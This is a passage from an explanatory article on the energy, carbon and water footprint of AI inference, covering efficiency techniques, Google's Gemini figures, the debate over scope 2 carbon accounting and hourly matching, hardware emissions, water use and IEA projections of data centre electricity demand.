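Companies can also save energy by using a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its parameters into groups, called experts, and activates only a few experts for each token. Chung and colleagues compared a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, which activates 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters, with a dense model, which uses all of its 32 billion. The mixture-of-experts model used 3.56 times less energy per token. The saving is smaller than the tenfold cut in active parameters because the chips still have to hold the whole model. A version with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, used more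 energy than the dense model because it needed more chips. These comparisons match models by size or family and don't show that the models answer equally well.

Mixture-of-experts models also slow down more under load. Each new request tends to use different experts, so the chip must fetch their parameters too. Ma and colleagues found that the wait between tokens grew 2.5 to 4 times when the batch size rose from one to 32.

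Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) puts inference at 0.27 joules per token for a model with 1 billion parameters, 0.68 for 7 billion and 1.44 for 13 billion. Replacing the largest with the middle one would therefore save just over half the energy, if the quality were good enough. In these experiments it was not: the distilled 7-billion model scored 0.78 on the paper's quality scale, against 0.99 for an ordinary 13-billion model. Distillation also takes energy of its own, which the smaller model has to earn back:

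Break-even tokens = extra training energy ÷ energy saved per token

If distillation took an extra 1,000 kWh (3.6 billion joules) and saved 0.76 joules per token, it would break even after about 4.7 billion tokens. That is about 9.5 million answers of 500 tokens each, a small number for a popular service.

A company with models of several sizes can also send each request to the smallest one likely to answer it correctly. *Measured Joules, Learned Routes* (Siddiqui, Rojas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a school maths problem about guessing the number of jelly beans in a jar. A model with half a billion parameters used 82 joules to solve it, and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model used 2,864. A different 8-billion-parameter model used 638 joules and got it wrong.

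It is hard to know in advance which requests are easy. Siddiqui and colleagues trained a small language model to choose among nine others, using measurements of each model's energy use and correctness. It matched the accuracy of an earlier router, and the models it chose used about 23% less energy per answer (1,692 joules against 2,192), not counting the router's own energy use. Reaching more than about 60% accuracy on their mixed test required the higher-energy models much more often, so savings shrink as users demand more accuracy. *Sustainable LLM Inference using Context-Aware Model Switching* (2026) reports a 67% energy saving with 93% of the response quality, but this is relative to sending every request to a large model, and the test used a single local machine.

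### Drafting with a small model

A large model can check several tokens in one pass but can write only one. In speculative decoding, a smaller model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model keeps those that come before the first one it rejects. The large model reads its weights from memory once for all the accepted tokens. Because the large model checks every draft, the method can speed up an answer without lowering its quality.

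Ma and colleagues tested five drafting schemes on 11 models. For a single user, the best scheme for each model cut decoding energy by a median of 54%. On Qwen3-14B, the saving fell from 54% for one user to 18% for a batch of 64, because batching had already spread most of the memory traffic across requests. In large batches, some schemes increased energy use because the large model processed drafts that it then rejected. *Benchmarking the Energy Savings with Speculative Decoding Strategies* (2026) also found schemes that answered faster than ordinary decoding but used more energy.

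A drafter's accuracy also depends on the type of text and its language. All the drafters that Ma and colleagues tested predicted computer code more accurately than conversation. The trained ones did worse in Romansh, a language with few speakers, than in English.

### Newer chips and better cooling

New chips do more work per joule, but the gain varies. Chung and colleagues compared NVIDIA's B200 with the older H100 under the same limits on response time. For language models, the B200 used less energy in 88% of comparisons. The median saving was 35%, and results ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more. The B200 did worst when responses had to be fast, because several H100s working in parallel could then run larger batches. For video generation, the median saving was only 4%.

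Better cooling can save a lot of energy at ordinary data centres but little at the most efficient ones. *Position* (2026), which argues for judging inference by the text it produces per unit of energy, gives an industry average PUE (total electricity use divided by the computing equipment's share) of about 1.56 and a range of 1.08 to 1.09 for leading sites. Moving a machine from an average site to one at 1.09 would cut its total electricity use by 30%. Google, already at 1.09, could save at most another 8% by eliminating all overhead. Some sites keep overhead low partly by evaporating water instead of running electric chillers, so a lower PUE can mean higher water use.

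### Google's 33-fold reduction

These savings do not fully multiply, because some techniques, such as batching and drafting, reduce the same memory reads. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that recent improvements in models, serving software and hardware could together cut energy use by a factor of 8 to 20. Google says it achieved a larger reduction in a single year. In *Our approach to energy innovation and AI’s environmental footprint*, Gomes (2025) announced that the energy used by the median Gemini text prompt had fallen 33-fold and its carbon footprint 44-fold, while the answers improved.

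Elsworth and colleagues attribute a 23-fold energy reduction between May 2024 and May 2025 to better models and a further 1.4-fold reduction to fuller use of machines, which multiply to about 32. They credit methods including mixture-of-experts designs, lower precision and speculative decoding, as well as distillation, which Google uses to make its smaller Flash models. They don't give separate figures for these methods, so nobody outside Google can tell which mattered most.

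For carbon, the paper gives the final amounts and the reductions, from which the starting amounts follow:

| Source of emissions | May 2024 (g per prompt) | May 2025 (g per prompt) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, after counting clean power contracts | 1.08 | 0.023 | 47-fold |
| Mainly making the hardware | 0.36 | 0.010 | 36-fold |
| Total | 1.44 | 0.033 | 44-fold |

Electricity emissions fell further than energy use because Google's figure for emissions per kilowatt-hour, which credits the clean power it buys, fell from 135 to 94 grams. The average for the grids that supply its data centres fell only from 366 to 345 grams. Calculated with the grid averages, the reduction in total emissions would be about 35-fold. Hardware emissions per prompt fell because each prompt needed less machine time.

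A 33-fold fall to 0.24 Wh implies that the median prompt used about 7.9 Wh in May 2024, more than twice de Vries's high estimate for ChatGPT. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from fixing an unusually inefficient service, which a company can only do once.

A change in the mix of models could also explain some of the 33-fold reduction. As Mytton points out, several models serve Gemini, and Google replaced some of them during the year, so the figure does not measure improvement in a single model. Because Google's median depends on which model serves the middle prompt, a modest shift in traffic can change it substantially. Suppose a large model uses 8 Wh per prompt and a small one uses 0.3 Wh. If the large model's share of prompts falls from 55% to 45%, the median falls from 8 Wh to 0.3 Wh, a 27-fold reduction, although neither model has changed. The mean falls by only 17%, from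 4.5 to 3.8 Wh.

Millions of new users asking short, simple questions would also lower the median without reducing the energy used by earlier users' requests. Google has not published its traffic by model, so the size of these effects is unknown. Sending prompts to a smaller model saves energy if the answers are as good. But neither the 0.24 Wh median nor the 33-fold reduction can be applied to Gemini's total consumption.

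### When a saving turns into a loss

Shortening the prompt seems an obvious way to save energy, because the model then has less to read. Johnson tested this with software that deletes the words it judges least informative, on coding, mathematics and general knowledge questions. He compared OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek-Chat, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek:

| Share of prompt kept | Correct answers | Energy, DeepSeek-Chat | Energy, GPT-4o-mini |
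|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26% | baseline | baseline |
| 70% | 1.5% | +257% | +2.4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | +753% | −26% |
| 30% | 0.2% | +2,140% | +22% |

DeepSeek-Chat wrote much longer answers when compression damaged the prompts, averaging 798 tokens at the heaviest compression instead of 21. The longer answers used much more energy than the shorter prompts saved. GPT-4o-mini's answers stayed short.

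Johnson had no access to either company's machines and estimated the energy with a formula based mainly on token counts and model size. The percentages are therefore rough, though Johnson did observe the 38-fold increase in output. The accuracy results matter more. A method that uses 26% less energy but makes almost every answer wrong saves nothing, because people will ask again. The collapse at 70% suggests that this compression method worked badly on these questions, and gentler ones may do better.

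The length of the context also affects where savings are available. Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Cost of Context*, ran an open model from Mistral on their own machines with inputs of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens. For two H200 chips handling one request at a time, they fitted this formula, where I is the number of input tokens and O the number of output tokens:

Energy in Wh = 0.0766 + 0.00000347 × I + 0.0000000000997 × I² + 0.000567 × O + 0.00000000859 × I × O

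The I² term arises because the model compares each input token with the others, and the I × O term because every output token has to take account of the whole input. For a 500-token answer, the formula gives:

| Part of the request | 10,000 input tokens (Wh) | 200,000 input tokens (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed overhead | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Reading the input (prefill) | 0.04 | 4.68 |
| Writing the answer (decode) | 0.33 | 1.14 |
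| Total | 0.45 | 5.90 |

When the input is 20 times as long, processing it before the answer begins (prefill) uses about 105 times as much energy, and generating each output token uses 3.5 times as much. Caching the entire input could save at most 10% of the energy for the request with the shorter input and 79% for the one with the longer input. Shortening the answer would save a larger share of the energy for the request with the shorter input. A large service would use less energy for either request because it processes requests in batches.

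The choice of unit can hide such differences. In one test by Vellaisamy and colleagues, lengthening the answers from 10 to 512 tokens cut the energy per output token by 90%, from 7.46 to 0.72 joules, because the fixed amount of energy used to read the prompt was spread over more tokens. But the total energy for the batch rose fivefold. A company that reported only energy per token could present this as a large gain in efficiency.

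### The commercial motive

Companies have strong reasons to adopt most of these methods, whatever they think about the climate. If each chip produces twice as many tokens an hour, a service needs half as many chips, and chips are expensive. Caching and speculative decoding also shorten the wait for an answer, which users notice. Batching lengthens the wait but spreads the cost of each chip over more customers.

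Limited electricity supply also gives companies a reason to use less energy per token. New power plants and grid connections take years to build, so many data centres have a fixed amount of power. According to a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Ma and colleagues, power limits OpenAI more than budget or floor space does. A site with 100 megawatts for its chips can produce 100 million tokens a second at one joule each, or 200 million at half a joule. The company can then sell twice as many tokens, but the site still draws 100 megawatts.

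*Toward Sustainable Distributed LLM Inference* (2026) notes that most systems for routing requests minimise cost or delay, and that cost is an imperfect guide to energy use and carbon emissions. Still, a company trying only to increase its profits would batch, cache, distil and buy efficient chips, so a pledge to do these things adds little to what it would have done anyway.

### Measures that do not pay for themselves

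The effect of environmental commitments could be easier to see in measures that save energy or carbon but not money, such as running chips more slowly. *GreenLLM* (2025) explains that the power a chip uses for computing rises roughly with the cube of its clock frequency, because a faster clock also needs a higher voltage. Halving the frequency cuts this power to about an eighth, so even if the job takes twice as long, the computing uses only about a quarter of the energy. Real savings are smaller because memory and idle circuits draw power for as long as the job lasts.

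Operators can save substantial energy by lowering a chip's clock speed. In tests of AI agents described in *KAIROS* (2026), lowering the clock from 1,680 to 900 megahertz cut energy use by about 30% with little effect on speed. Below 900 megahertz, energy use rose sharply because unfinished requests piled up, filled the memory and pushed out cached context that the chips then had to process again. The system in *AdaptShift* (2026), which adjusts the clock to the load, used 20% to 40% less GPU energy than NVIDIA's default settings while keeping response times within set limits. Operators can also cap a chip's power. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a literature review, cites a test on an older model in which a cap saved 22% to 24% of the energy and reduced performance by 5% to 8%. However, a cap does nothing if the chip already draws less than the limit, as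 *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) points out.

A company might not cap its chips' power because the slowdown can cost more than the electricity saved. Suppose a chip costs one dollar an hour to own and uses seven cents' worth of electricity. A power cap that cuts the energy per task by 23% saves less than two cents. If the cap also slows the chip by 6%, the company needs about six cents' worth of extra chip time to do the same work. A cap can make more sense at night, when spare chips can run slowly without delaying anyone, and at sites short of power, where it lets the company run more chips on the same supply.

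Companies can also move work to hours or places with cleaner electricity. This can cut emissions considerably, though it may not save any energy. Johnson cites a 2020 study that found emissions from the same computation were up to 30 times higher in Estonia than in Quebec, and describes a Google system that shifts flexible work in this way. Chat requests need a prompt answer, but they can go to another site. *XWind* (2026) proposes routing requests among data centres at renewable energy farms. Jobs without a deadline, such as processing a large archive, can wait for hours.

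The main cost of shifting work to hours with cleaner electricity is idle equipment. If chips run only during the cleanest 12 hours of the day, a company needs twice as many to do the same work. Moving a long conversation to another site may also mean processing its cached context again. Electricity is sometimes cheaper during the cleaner hours, and the savings would then offset part of the cost.

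Keeping hardware longer avoids the emissions from making its replacement, but it usually means using more electricity. Google's figures allow a rough comparison if we assume that a new chip would use 35% less energy, the median saving that Chung and colleagues found for the B200. With Google's clean power contracts counted, an old chip emits 0.023 grams per prompt from electricity, and its manufacturing emissions have already occurred. A new chip would emit 0.025 grams, with 0.015 from electricity and 0.010 from manufacture, so keeping the old chip is slightly better. At the average mix of the local grids, the old chip emits 0.083 grams and the new one 0.064, including manufacture, so replacing it is better. Whether keeping old chips reduces emissions therefore depends on how clean their electricity really is. A company short of power has a commercial reason to replace them either way, because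 a newer chip can produce more tokens from the same supply.

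## How is electricity turned into a carbon and water figure?

To convert electricity into carbon emissions, accountants multiply the amount used by its carbon intensity. The hard part is deciding which power plants a company's electricity came from, because every plant on a grid feeds the same wires and nobody can trace a kilowatt-hour from a wind farm to a data centre. Accountants therefore need a rule for dividing the emissions among customers. Two rules are in use, and for the same building one can give 40,000 tonnes and the other zero.

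Most large companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol), a set of standards overseen by two non-profits, the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. Its guidance on scope 2, the emissions from purchased energy, dates from 2015. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) explains that companies must report a location-based figure, and a market-based one wherever contractual information exists.

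### Location-based and market-based accounting

The location-based method uses the average emissions of the grid where the machines run, regardless of the company's electricity contracts. The result falls if the company uses less electricity or moves to a cleaner grid, or if its existing grid becomes cleaner.

The market-based method calculates emissions from a company's electricity contracts. The simplest kind is a renewable energy certificate, a tradable claim to one megawatt-hour of renewable generation. A wind farm can sell its electricity to one customer and the certificate to another, who may be on a different grid. The buyer of the certificate counts one megawatt-hour of its own consumption as wind power, with no emissions.

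A power purchase agreement is a larger commitment. The company agrees to buy a plant's output for many years, often before it is built, and normally receives the certificates too. The electricity need not reach the company's site. In many agreements, the plant sells its power on the local market, and either the company or the developer pays the other the difference between the market price and a fixed price.

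Companies also need an emissions figure for electricity that no contract covers. Using the grid average would count some clean power twice, because it includes wind farms whose certificates other companies have already claimed. The guidance therefore recommends a residual mix, the average for electricity that nobody has claimed, which is usually dirtier than the grid average. Where no residual mix is available, companies may use the grid average.

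The carbon figure also depends on whether clean power is matched to consumption by the year or by the hour. Under annual matching, a company compares its total clean megawatt-hours for the year with its total consumption, so solar power from a June afternoon can count toward consumption on a December night. Hourly matching counts clean power only if it was generated in the same hour and on the same grid as the consumption.

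### One data centre, several totals

A hypothetical data centre shows how much the results can differ. It uses 100,000 MWh a year at a steady rate, on a grid with an average of 400 grams per kWh and a residual mix of 450. Its location-based total is 40,000 tonnes, whatever the company buys.

If the company buys no certificates, its market-based total is 45,000 tonnes, because all its electricity is counted at the residual mix's emission rate. If it buys 60,000 certificates from an old wind farm, only 40,000 MWh are counted at that rate, and the total drops to 18,000 tonnes. With 100,000 certificates, the total drops to zero.

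Suppose the company instead signs a purchase agreement with a new solar farm that generates 100,000 MWh a year on the same grid. Annual matching again gives zero. But the farm produces far more than the data centre needs at noon and nothing at night, so only 40,000 MWh of its output coincides with the data centre's consumption. Under hourly matching, the other 60,000 MWh of consumption counts at the residual mix. A battery that moved 20,000 MWh of solar power from midday to the evening would reduce the total further, ignoring battery losses.

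| What the company buys | Matching | Consumption counted as clean (MWh) | Market-based emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 0 | 45,000 |
| 60,000 certificates | annual | 60,000 | 18,000 |
| 100,000 certificates | annual | 100,000 | 0 |
| Output of a new solar farm | annual | 100,000 | 0 |
| Output of a new solar farm | hourly | 40,000 | 27,000 |
| The same, with a battery | hourly | 60,000 | 18,000 |

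Under annual matching, the battery doesn't lower the company's reported figure, which is already zero without it. The new solar farm and the old wind farm also count the same, although the solar farm adds a power plant to the grid and the wind farm may change nothing.

These totals are inventories, which share out emissions that have already occurred. They don't measure how the company's actions changed emissions. Estimating that change, which the standards call consequential accounting, requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The contract avoids 40,000 tonnes a year if the solar farm exists only because of it and displaces gas power at 400 grams per kWh, but it avoids nothing if the developer would have built the farm anyway.

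### The carbon in a Gemini prompt

Google's figure for its Gemini assistant, 0.03 grams of CO2 equivalent for the median text prompt, is market-based. To reach it, Elsworth and colleagues took the 2024 average for Google's grids and subtracted 251 grams per kWh for the clean power the company had bought. Without that step, or at the US average, the same 0.24 Wh gives a much higher figure:

| Emissions factor | Grams per kWh | Electricity for one prompt (g) | With hardware (g) |
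|---|---|---|---|
| Google, after clean power purchases | 94 | 0.023 | 0.033 |
| Average of Google's grids | 345 | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| US average | 341 | 0.082 | 0.092 |

The grid-based figure is nearly three times the published one. For one short question the difference is trivial, but it grows with use. Hausfather's eight weeks of coding with AI agents took an estimated 170 kWh, which comes to 58 kilograms at the US average and 16 at Google's market-based factor. (He used another company's models, so the second number is only an illustration.)

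Mytton asked Google to also publish location-based emissions per prompt. These would show the local impact and inform the debate about clean power purchases. Without them, critics can easily accuse the company of hiding emissions in its accounts. The published figure of 0.03 grams reflects both efficient machines and clean power contracts, and readers can't tell from it alone how much each one lowered the total.

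Google has a reasonable case for using the market-based method, which follows the GHG Protocol and, as Elsworth and colleagues point out, credits companies for buying carbon-free energy. They count these purchases among Google's ways of reducing emissions, along with better models and chips, and a location-based figure would barely reflect them. Mytton accepts the market-based method for an average across a worldwide fleet. Elsworth and colleagues also give the grid average, so anyone can recalculate the emissions with it, although Vahdat and Dean left it out of the public summary that most people will have read.

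The location-based figure is clearly better for comparing the efficiency of two AI services, because a company can't improve it by buying certificates. Whether the market-based figure should count at all as a measure of climate impact depends on what those purchases achieve.

### Do certificates and contracts cut emissions?

A clean power purchase is additional if it causes generation that would not have happened otherwise. Certificates on their own often fail this test because the revenue they provide is small and unreliable. Suppose a wind farm earns $40 for each megawatt-hour of electricity and another $2 for the certificate. A bank is unlikely to lend against that extra 5%, since certificate prices fluctuate and the buyer may not return next year. If the wind farm is 15 years old, the money can't have caused its construction.

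*Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (Bjørn, Lloyd and colleagues, 2022) examines 115 companies whose climate targets had outside approval. Their combined reported scope 2 emissions fell by 31% from 2015 to 2019, but by only 10% without the reductions that came from certificates. The reported trend was in line with limiting warming to 1.5°C, while the adjusted one was barely in line with "well below 2°C". If companies went on using certificates at the same rate, 42% of the scope 2 cuts they had promised would not be real.

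These numbers assume that buying certificates does not lead to new renewable generation. Bjørn and colleagues relied on earlier research which found that such an effect was unlikely, and did not track whether the purchases they studied had one. If a fifth of the certificates had been effective, the true reduction would have been somewhat above 10%. Even if the assumption is wrong, certificates accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement the companies reported.

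Jones, who writes for the Center for Resource Solutions, a non-profit that certifies renewable energy, rightly says that certificates stop two customers from claiming the same megawatt-hour and that stricter systems would need the same tracking. Jones also argues that certificates pool demand from many buyers, and that clean power needs far more demand because renewables supply only about a quarter of American generation. This second argument assumes that more purchases lead to more power plants, which is disputed.

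Long-term purchase agreements are more likely to add renewable generation that would not otherwise have been built. A fixed price for 15 years protects the developer if market prices fall, and a lender can rely on it. Even so, another buyer might have signed if the first had not. Solar and wind power are now cheap enough in many places that developers would build a lot of both even without corporate customers.

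Researchers test this with models that find the lowest-cost mix of power plants for a region to build and run. They run the model without corporate purchases, then add companies that must meet a given matching rule, and compare total emissions. A Princeton University team tested annual and hourly matching this way in a study published in *Joule* in January 2024. According to Princeton Engineering, annual matching was "almost entirely ineffective" at reducing long-term emissions in the United States. Of the strategies the team studied, only hourly matching consistently lowered system-wide emissions.

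Annual matching can do little to reduce emissions. In a hypothetical region, developers plan to build 50 TWh a year of solar generation by 2030 because it is profitable. Companies then sign contracts for 30 TWh of it. The developers still build 50 TWh and sell the other 20 to other customers. The companies report zero emissions, but the grid is no cleaner than it would have been without the contracts. Under hourly matching, the companies also need clean power on winter nights. The planned solar farms can't supply it, so somebody has to build batteries, geothermal plants or other sources that the region would otherwise have lacked.

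Hourly matching doesn't guarantee lower emissions either. A company could match its night-time use with power from an old nuclear station or dam, leaving other customers with more fossil power. Many researchers therefore want the power to come from a new plant, on the same grid and in the same hour as the company's use. Even a new plant might have been planned before the company agreed to buy its power.

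*System Impacts of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement and "Emissionality" Strategies*, from the US Electric Power Research Institute, modelled hourly matching with a different tool. It found that the practice can reduce emissions, but that the effect depends on government incentives, regional conditions and the available technology. Weather adds to the cost, according to NYU Tandon's *New Study Highlights the Weather-Driven Costs of 24/7 Clean Power Matching*. A mix of wind, solar and batteries that covers every hour of an average year will fall short in a calm, cloudy year unless the company pays for spare capacity.

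These results all come from models, and nobody can test them by rerunning a real grid without its corporate buyers. They are still strong enough to reject the idea that an operation with a market-based total of zero has no effect on emissions. That idea is weakest when the company buys unbundled certificates from old plants. It is much stronger when the company signs a contract that brings a new plant to the same grid and supplies power when the company needs it.

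### Rewriting the Scope 2 rules

The GHG Protocol began revising its scope 2 guidance in 2022. About 45 experts spent two years on proposals, which went to public consultation from October 2025 to January 2026. The main proposal would require large organisations to match their market-based claims to their electricity use hour by hour. A second would require the clean power to come from somewhere that could plausibly deliver it to the company's site. Smaller organisations could keep annual matching, existing long-term contracts could receive special treatment, and companies without hourly meters could estimate their hourly use from standard profiles. Where no residual mix existed, companies would count uncovered electricity as fossil power rather than average grid power.

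Nearly 1,100 people and organisations responded. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) breaks down the 909 who rated hourly matching:

| Respondents | Number | Support | Low or no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 429 | 12% | 82% |
| Industry groups | 76 | 12% | 82% |
| Non-profit organisations | 71 | 49% | 45% |
| Academics and researchers | 31 | 48% | 45% |
| Data and software providers | 21 | 81% | 19% |
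| All, including other groups | 909 | 22% | 70% |

The respondents chose to take part, and nearly half were companies, so the 70% does not measure expert opinion. Many also had money at stake. Companies that now report zero would have to report emissions or buy more expensive power, while data providers would gain customers for hourly tracking.

Among the opponents, 87% feared that requiring hourly matching would discourage companies worldwide from buying clean power, and 86% objected to the administrative burden. About 71% doubted that it would make inventories meaningfully more accurate, since matching over even the shortest periods can't trace electricity through a shared grid. Others pointed to countries in Africa and Asia where utilities and certificate registries can't supply hourly data. Almost all the supporters (96%) said hourly matching would better reflect how grids work, and they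 usually gave the example that it would stop companies from claiming solar power for electricity used at night.

In 2024, Google, Vodafone, AstraZeneca and Iron Mountain's data centre business backed a coalition for hourly matching on local grids, according to a briefing by the German research group NewClimate Institute (2024). Amazon and Meta supported a rival proposal, the Emissions First Partnership, which would credit companies for the emissions their purchases avoid, even on distant grids. NewClimate Institute considers this a loosening of the current rules.

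By April 2026, 66 companies and industry organisations had signed a statement against the proposed changes. 9to5Mac's *Apple among companies objecting to proposed clean energy reporting changes* (2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Salesforce and the Chinese carmaker BYD among the signatories. ESG Today reported that they wanted the hourly and delivery rules to be optional, and argued that a mandate would discourage the long-term contracts that help the grid most. Mel Shank of the clothing company Patagonia told Insurance Journal (2026) that the rule would have "a chilling effect on investment in renewable energy". Patagonia was also worried about its suppliers, because a small factory may find hourly contracts much harder to arrange than Google does.

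Google has bought clean power by the hour for years, so it would probably look good under a stricter rule. It argues that hourly tracking supports a cleaner and more reliable grid. *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes Google's use of granular certificates, which record the hour of generation as well as the amount. Stone, in *'No longer fit for purpose'*, reports that 13 investors with more than 1.2 trillion dollars in assets have also called for change, urging GHG Protocol to update its guidance.

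The dispute depends largely on what share of today's purchases is additional. Suppose companies buy 100 TWh a year under annual matching, and an hourly rule would cut this to 40 TWh, half of it additional. The hourly rule would raise new clean generation from 5 TWh to 20 if 5% of today's purchases are additional, but lower it from 60 TWh to 20 if 60% are. The Princeton results suggest that the United States is closer to the first case. Countries where developers struggle to finance any solar farm may be closer to the second.

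Other critics object to the whole approach. WattTime's *Experts warn GHG Protocol's Scope 2 accounting proposal focuses on accuracy* argues for consequential accounting, in which a company would get more credit for replacing coal power abroad than for adding solar power to a local grid that already has plenty. WattTime is a non-profit that sells the kind of emissions data this would require. Consequential figures are closer to what matters for the climate, but they depend on a guess about what would otherwise have happened, and the company making the claim has an incentive to guess in its own favor.

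GHG Protocol's governing board discussed this on 14 July 2026. The minutes, GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), describe two theories of how corporate purchases help. Under the first, purchases must meet the conditions of hour, place and new construction so that demand pays for new plants where companies need them. Under the second, annual matching with wide or no geographic limits lets as many buyers as possible take part. In an informal poll, a supermajority favoured developing two separate market-based metrics, each supporting different claims. The board made no formal decision and left open whether either metric would be compulsory. With two such metrics, the invented data centre with its solar farm might report 40,000 tonnes by location, 27,000 by the strict market-based metric and zero by the loose one.

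GHG Protocol is merging its corporate standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). GHG Protocol (2026) expects to consult on a joint draft in the second quarter of 2027 and publish the final standard in the fourth quarter of 2028. Trellis' *GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines* quotes GHG Protocol's chief executive, Tim Mohin, as saying that "the plurality of the respondents want a more rigorous standard". This seems inconsistent with the figures on hourly matching, unless he meant another kind of rigour. Mohin also said it was unclear whether another draft of the scope 2 changes would appear separately.

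The Science Based Targets initiative, which approves corporate climate targets, will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026). Until GHG Protocol finishes its own revision, its 2015 rules remain in force, and a company can still report zero emissions from its electricity based on annual certificates.

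### Emissions from making the hardware

Clean electricity contracts for a data centre do nothing about the emissions from making its chips, servers and buildings. To include these embodied emissions in a figure per prompt, an analyst spreads them over the machine's working life:

Embodied emissions per prompt = emissions from manufacture ÷ (hours in service × prompts per hour)

Suppose making a server emits 5 tonnes. Over six years, or about 52,600 hours, that is 95 grams an hour. If the server handles an average of 10,000 prompts an hour, each prompt's share is 0.0095 grams. Replacing the server after four years raises that share to 0.014 grams, and leaving the server idle half the time doubles the emissions per prompt. The analyst has to guess the lifetime in advance, and a company that assumes six years but scraps its chips after four will have under-reported its emissions.

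Elsworth and colleagues estimate 0.010 grams per prompt for the accelerators, processors and memory, including a small amount of Google's direct emissions. This is 30% of the market-based total but only 11% of the location-based one. The share is larger in the market-based total only because clean power contracts reduce its electricity figure.

Manufacturing's share is larger still for companies as a whole. NewClimate Institute (2026) attributes about half of big technology companies' emissions to data centre electricity and the other half to suppliers' manufacturing, mainly of semiconductors. Part of the difference arises because, under the GHG Protocol's scope 3 rules, a company counts all the emissions from making a machine in the year it buys the machine, rather than spreading them over later years. A company that doubles its chip purchases therefore reports an immediate jump in emissions,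 while its figure per prompt hardly changes. Company totals also include buildings and, for some firms, phones and laptops.

Chip factories use a lot of electricity, so the choice between location-based and market-based figures also applies to emissions from the supply chain. NewClimate Institute says GHG Protocol's current rules require location-based figures for scope 3, and calls it "common malpractice" for big technology companies to use market-based ones. If a buyer counts certificates against its supplier's electricity, the reported emissions of each chip fall even though the factory still draws the same power from the same grid.

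### Water for cooling and water for power

A data centre uses water mainly for cooling, and much of it evaporates. Withdrawal is the water a site takes in, and consumption is the part it does not return. Google consumes about 80% of the water it withdraws. Elsworth and colleagues use consumption because it better measures what a local supply loses.

Google's data centres evaporated on average 1.15 litres of fresh water for each kWh that reached the computing equipment. Applied to a Gemini prompt, without the energy for cooling and other overheads, the calculation is:

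0.22 Wh × 1.15 litres per kWh ≈ 0.25 ml

Google's published figure is 0.26 ml, or about five drops, and rounding probably explains the difference. This figure covers only the water that evaporates at the data centre. Coal, gas and nuclear plants also evaporate water to condense their steam, and Mytton notes that power generation is usually the larger part of the total. If the plants supplying Google consumed 3 litres per kWh, the prompt's 0.24 Wh would add 0.72 ml, for a total of about 1 ml. The actual amount added depends on the grid. Wind and solar farms need hardly any water, while analysts disagree over how much of the evaporation from a dam's reservoir to attribute to its electricity.

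The narrow boundary makes some comparisons unfair. Elsworth and colleagues call Google's 0.26 ml orders of magnitude lower than two other estimates. One is Mistral's 45 ml for a 400-token reply, from a life-cycle assessment. The other, by Li and colleagues, is 10 to 50 ml for a medium-length GPT-3 response and includes water used at power plants. Adding that water to Google's figure would still leave it at roughly 1 ml, so the boundary explains only part of the gap. Older models, longer answers and less efficient servers may account for much of the rest. Altman's water figure for ChatGPT, also unexplained, was about 0.3 ml per query.

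The effect of using water depends on where and when people need it, whereas carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted. An average across many sites doesn't show where or when the water was used. For example, two data centres might each use 100 million kWh a year for computing, with one in a rainy region evaporating 2 litres per kWh and the other in a desert evaporating 0.3. Their average is 1.15 litres per kWh, the same as Google's. If they exchanged cooling systems, the average would not change, but the desert site would evaporate 200 million litres a year instead of 30 million.

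An annual figure also hides seasonal differences in water use. Evaporative cooling needs the most water in hot weather, when rivers are low and farms and households need more too. A town could have enough water for a data centre over the year and still run short in August. Elsworth and colleagues chose an annual fleet average to smooth out differences between seasons and sites, which suits an estimate for a typical prompt but doesn't help a town decide whether to allow a new data centre.

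Under a framework Google adopted in 2023, new data centres in places with high water stress are to use air cooling in normal operation. This protects the local supply but generally takes more electricity, which can increase carbon emissions and the water consumed at power plants, possibly in another river basin. Google also aims to replenish 120% of the fresh water it consumes, averaged across its offices and data centres. A company could meet such a target by restoring wetlands in one river basin while a town's water supply in another continued to shrink.

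## How large is AI's total footprint?

The world's data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, slightly more than 1.5% of global consumption, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026). The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that their consumption grew by 17% that year, while global electricity demand grew by 3%. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres, which contain large numbers of GPUs or similar chips, grew by 50%.

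The agency expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. The United States and China account for nearly four-fifths of the growth:

| | 2024 (TWh) | 2025 (TWh) | 2030, projected (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 416 | 485 | 945 |
| United States | 183 | 224 | 426 |
| China | 102 | 117 | 277 |
| Europe | 68 | 72 | 114 |

Generating this electricity emitted about 180 million tonnes of CO2 a year when the agency published its 2025 report, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). That was about 0.4% of the world's 41.6 billion tonnes. The agency now projects that data centres will use 1,193 TWh in 2035 and emit about 350 million tonnes, or about 2% of the power sector's emissions. This assumes that emissions per kWh will fall by about a third, from 430 grams to roughly 290. Without that fall, data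 centres would emit more than 500 million tonnes. None of these figures include emissions from making chips and buildings.

### Counting servers

Nobody meters all the world's data centres, so the agency estimates their consumption from the equipment inside them. Its analysts start with industry data on how many servers manufacturers ship each year and work out how many are still in use. They then estimate each server's average power:

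Server power = idle power + (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation

They add storage and network equipment, multiply by a PUE that depends on the climate and type of data centre, and sum the results for all regions. The total excludes the networks that carry data to users.

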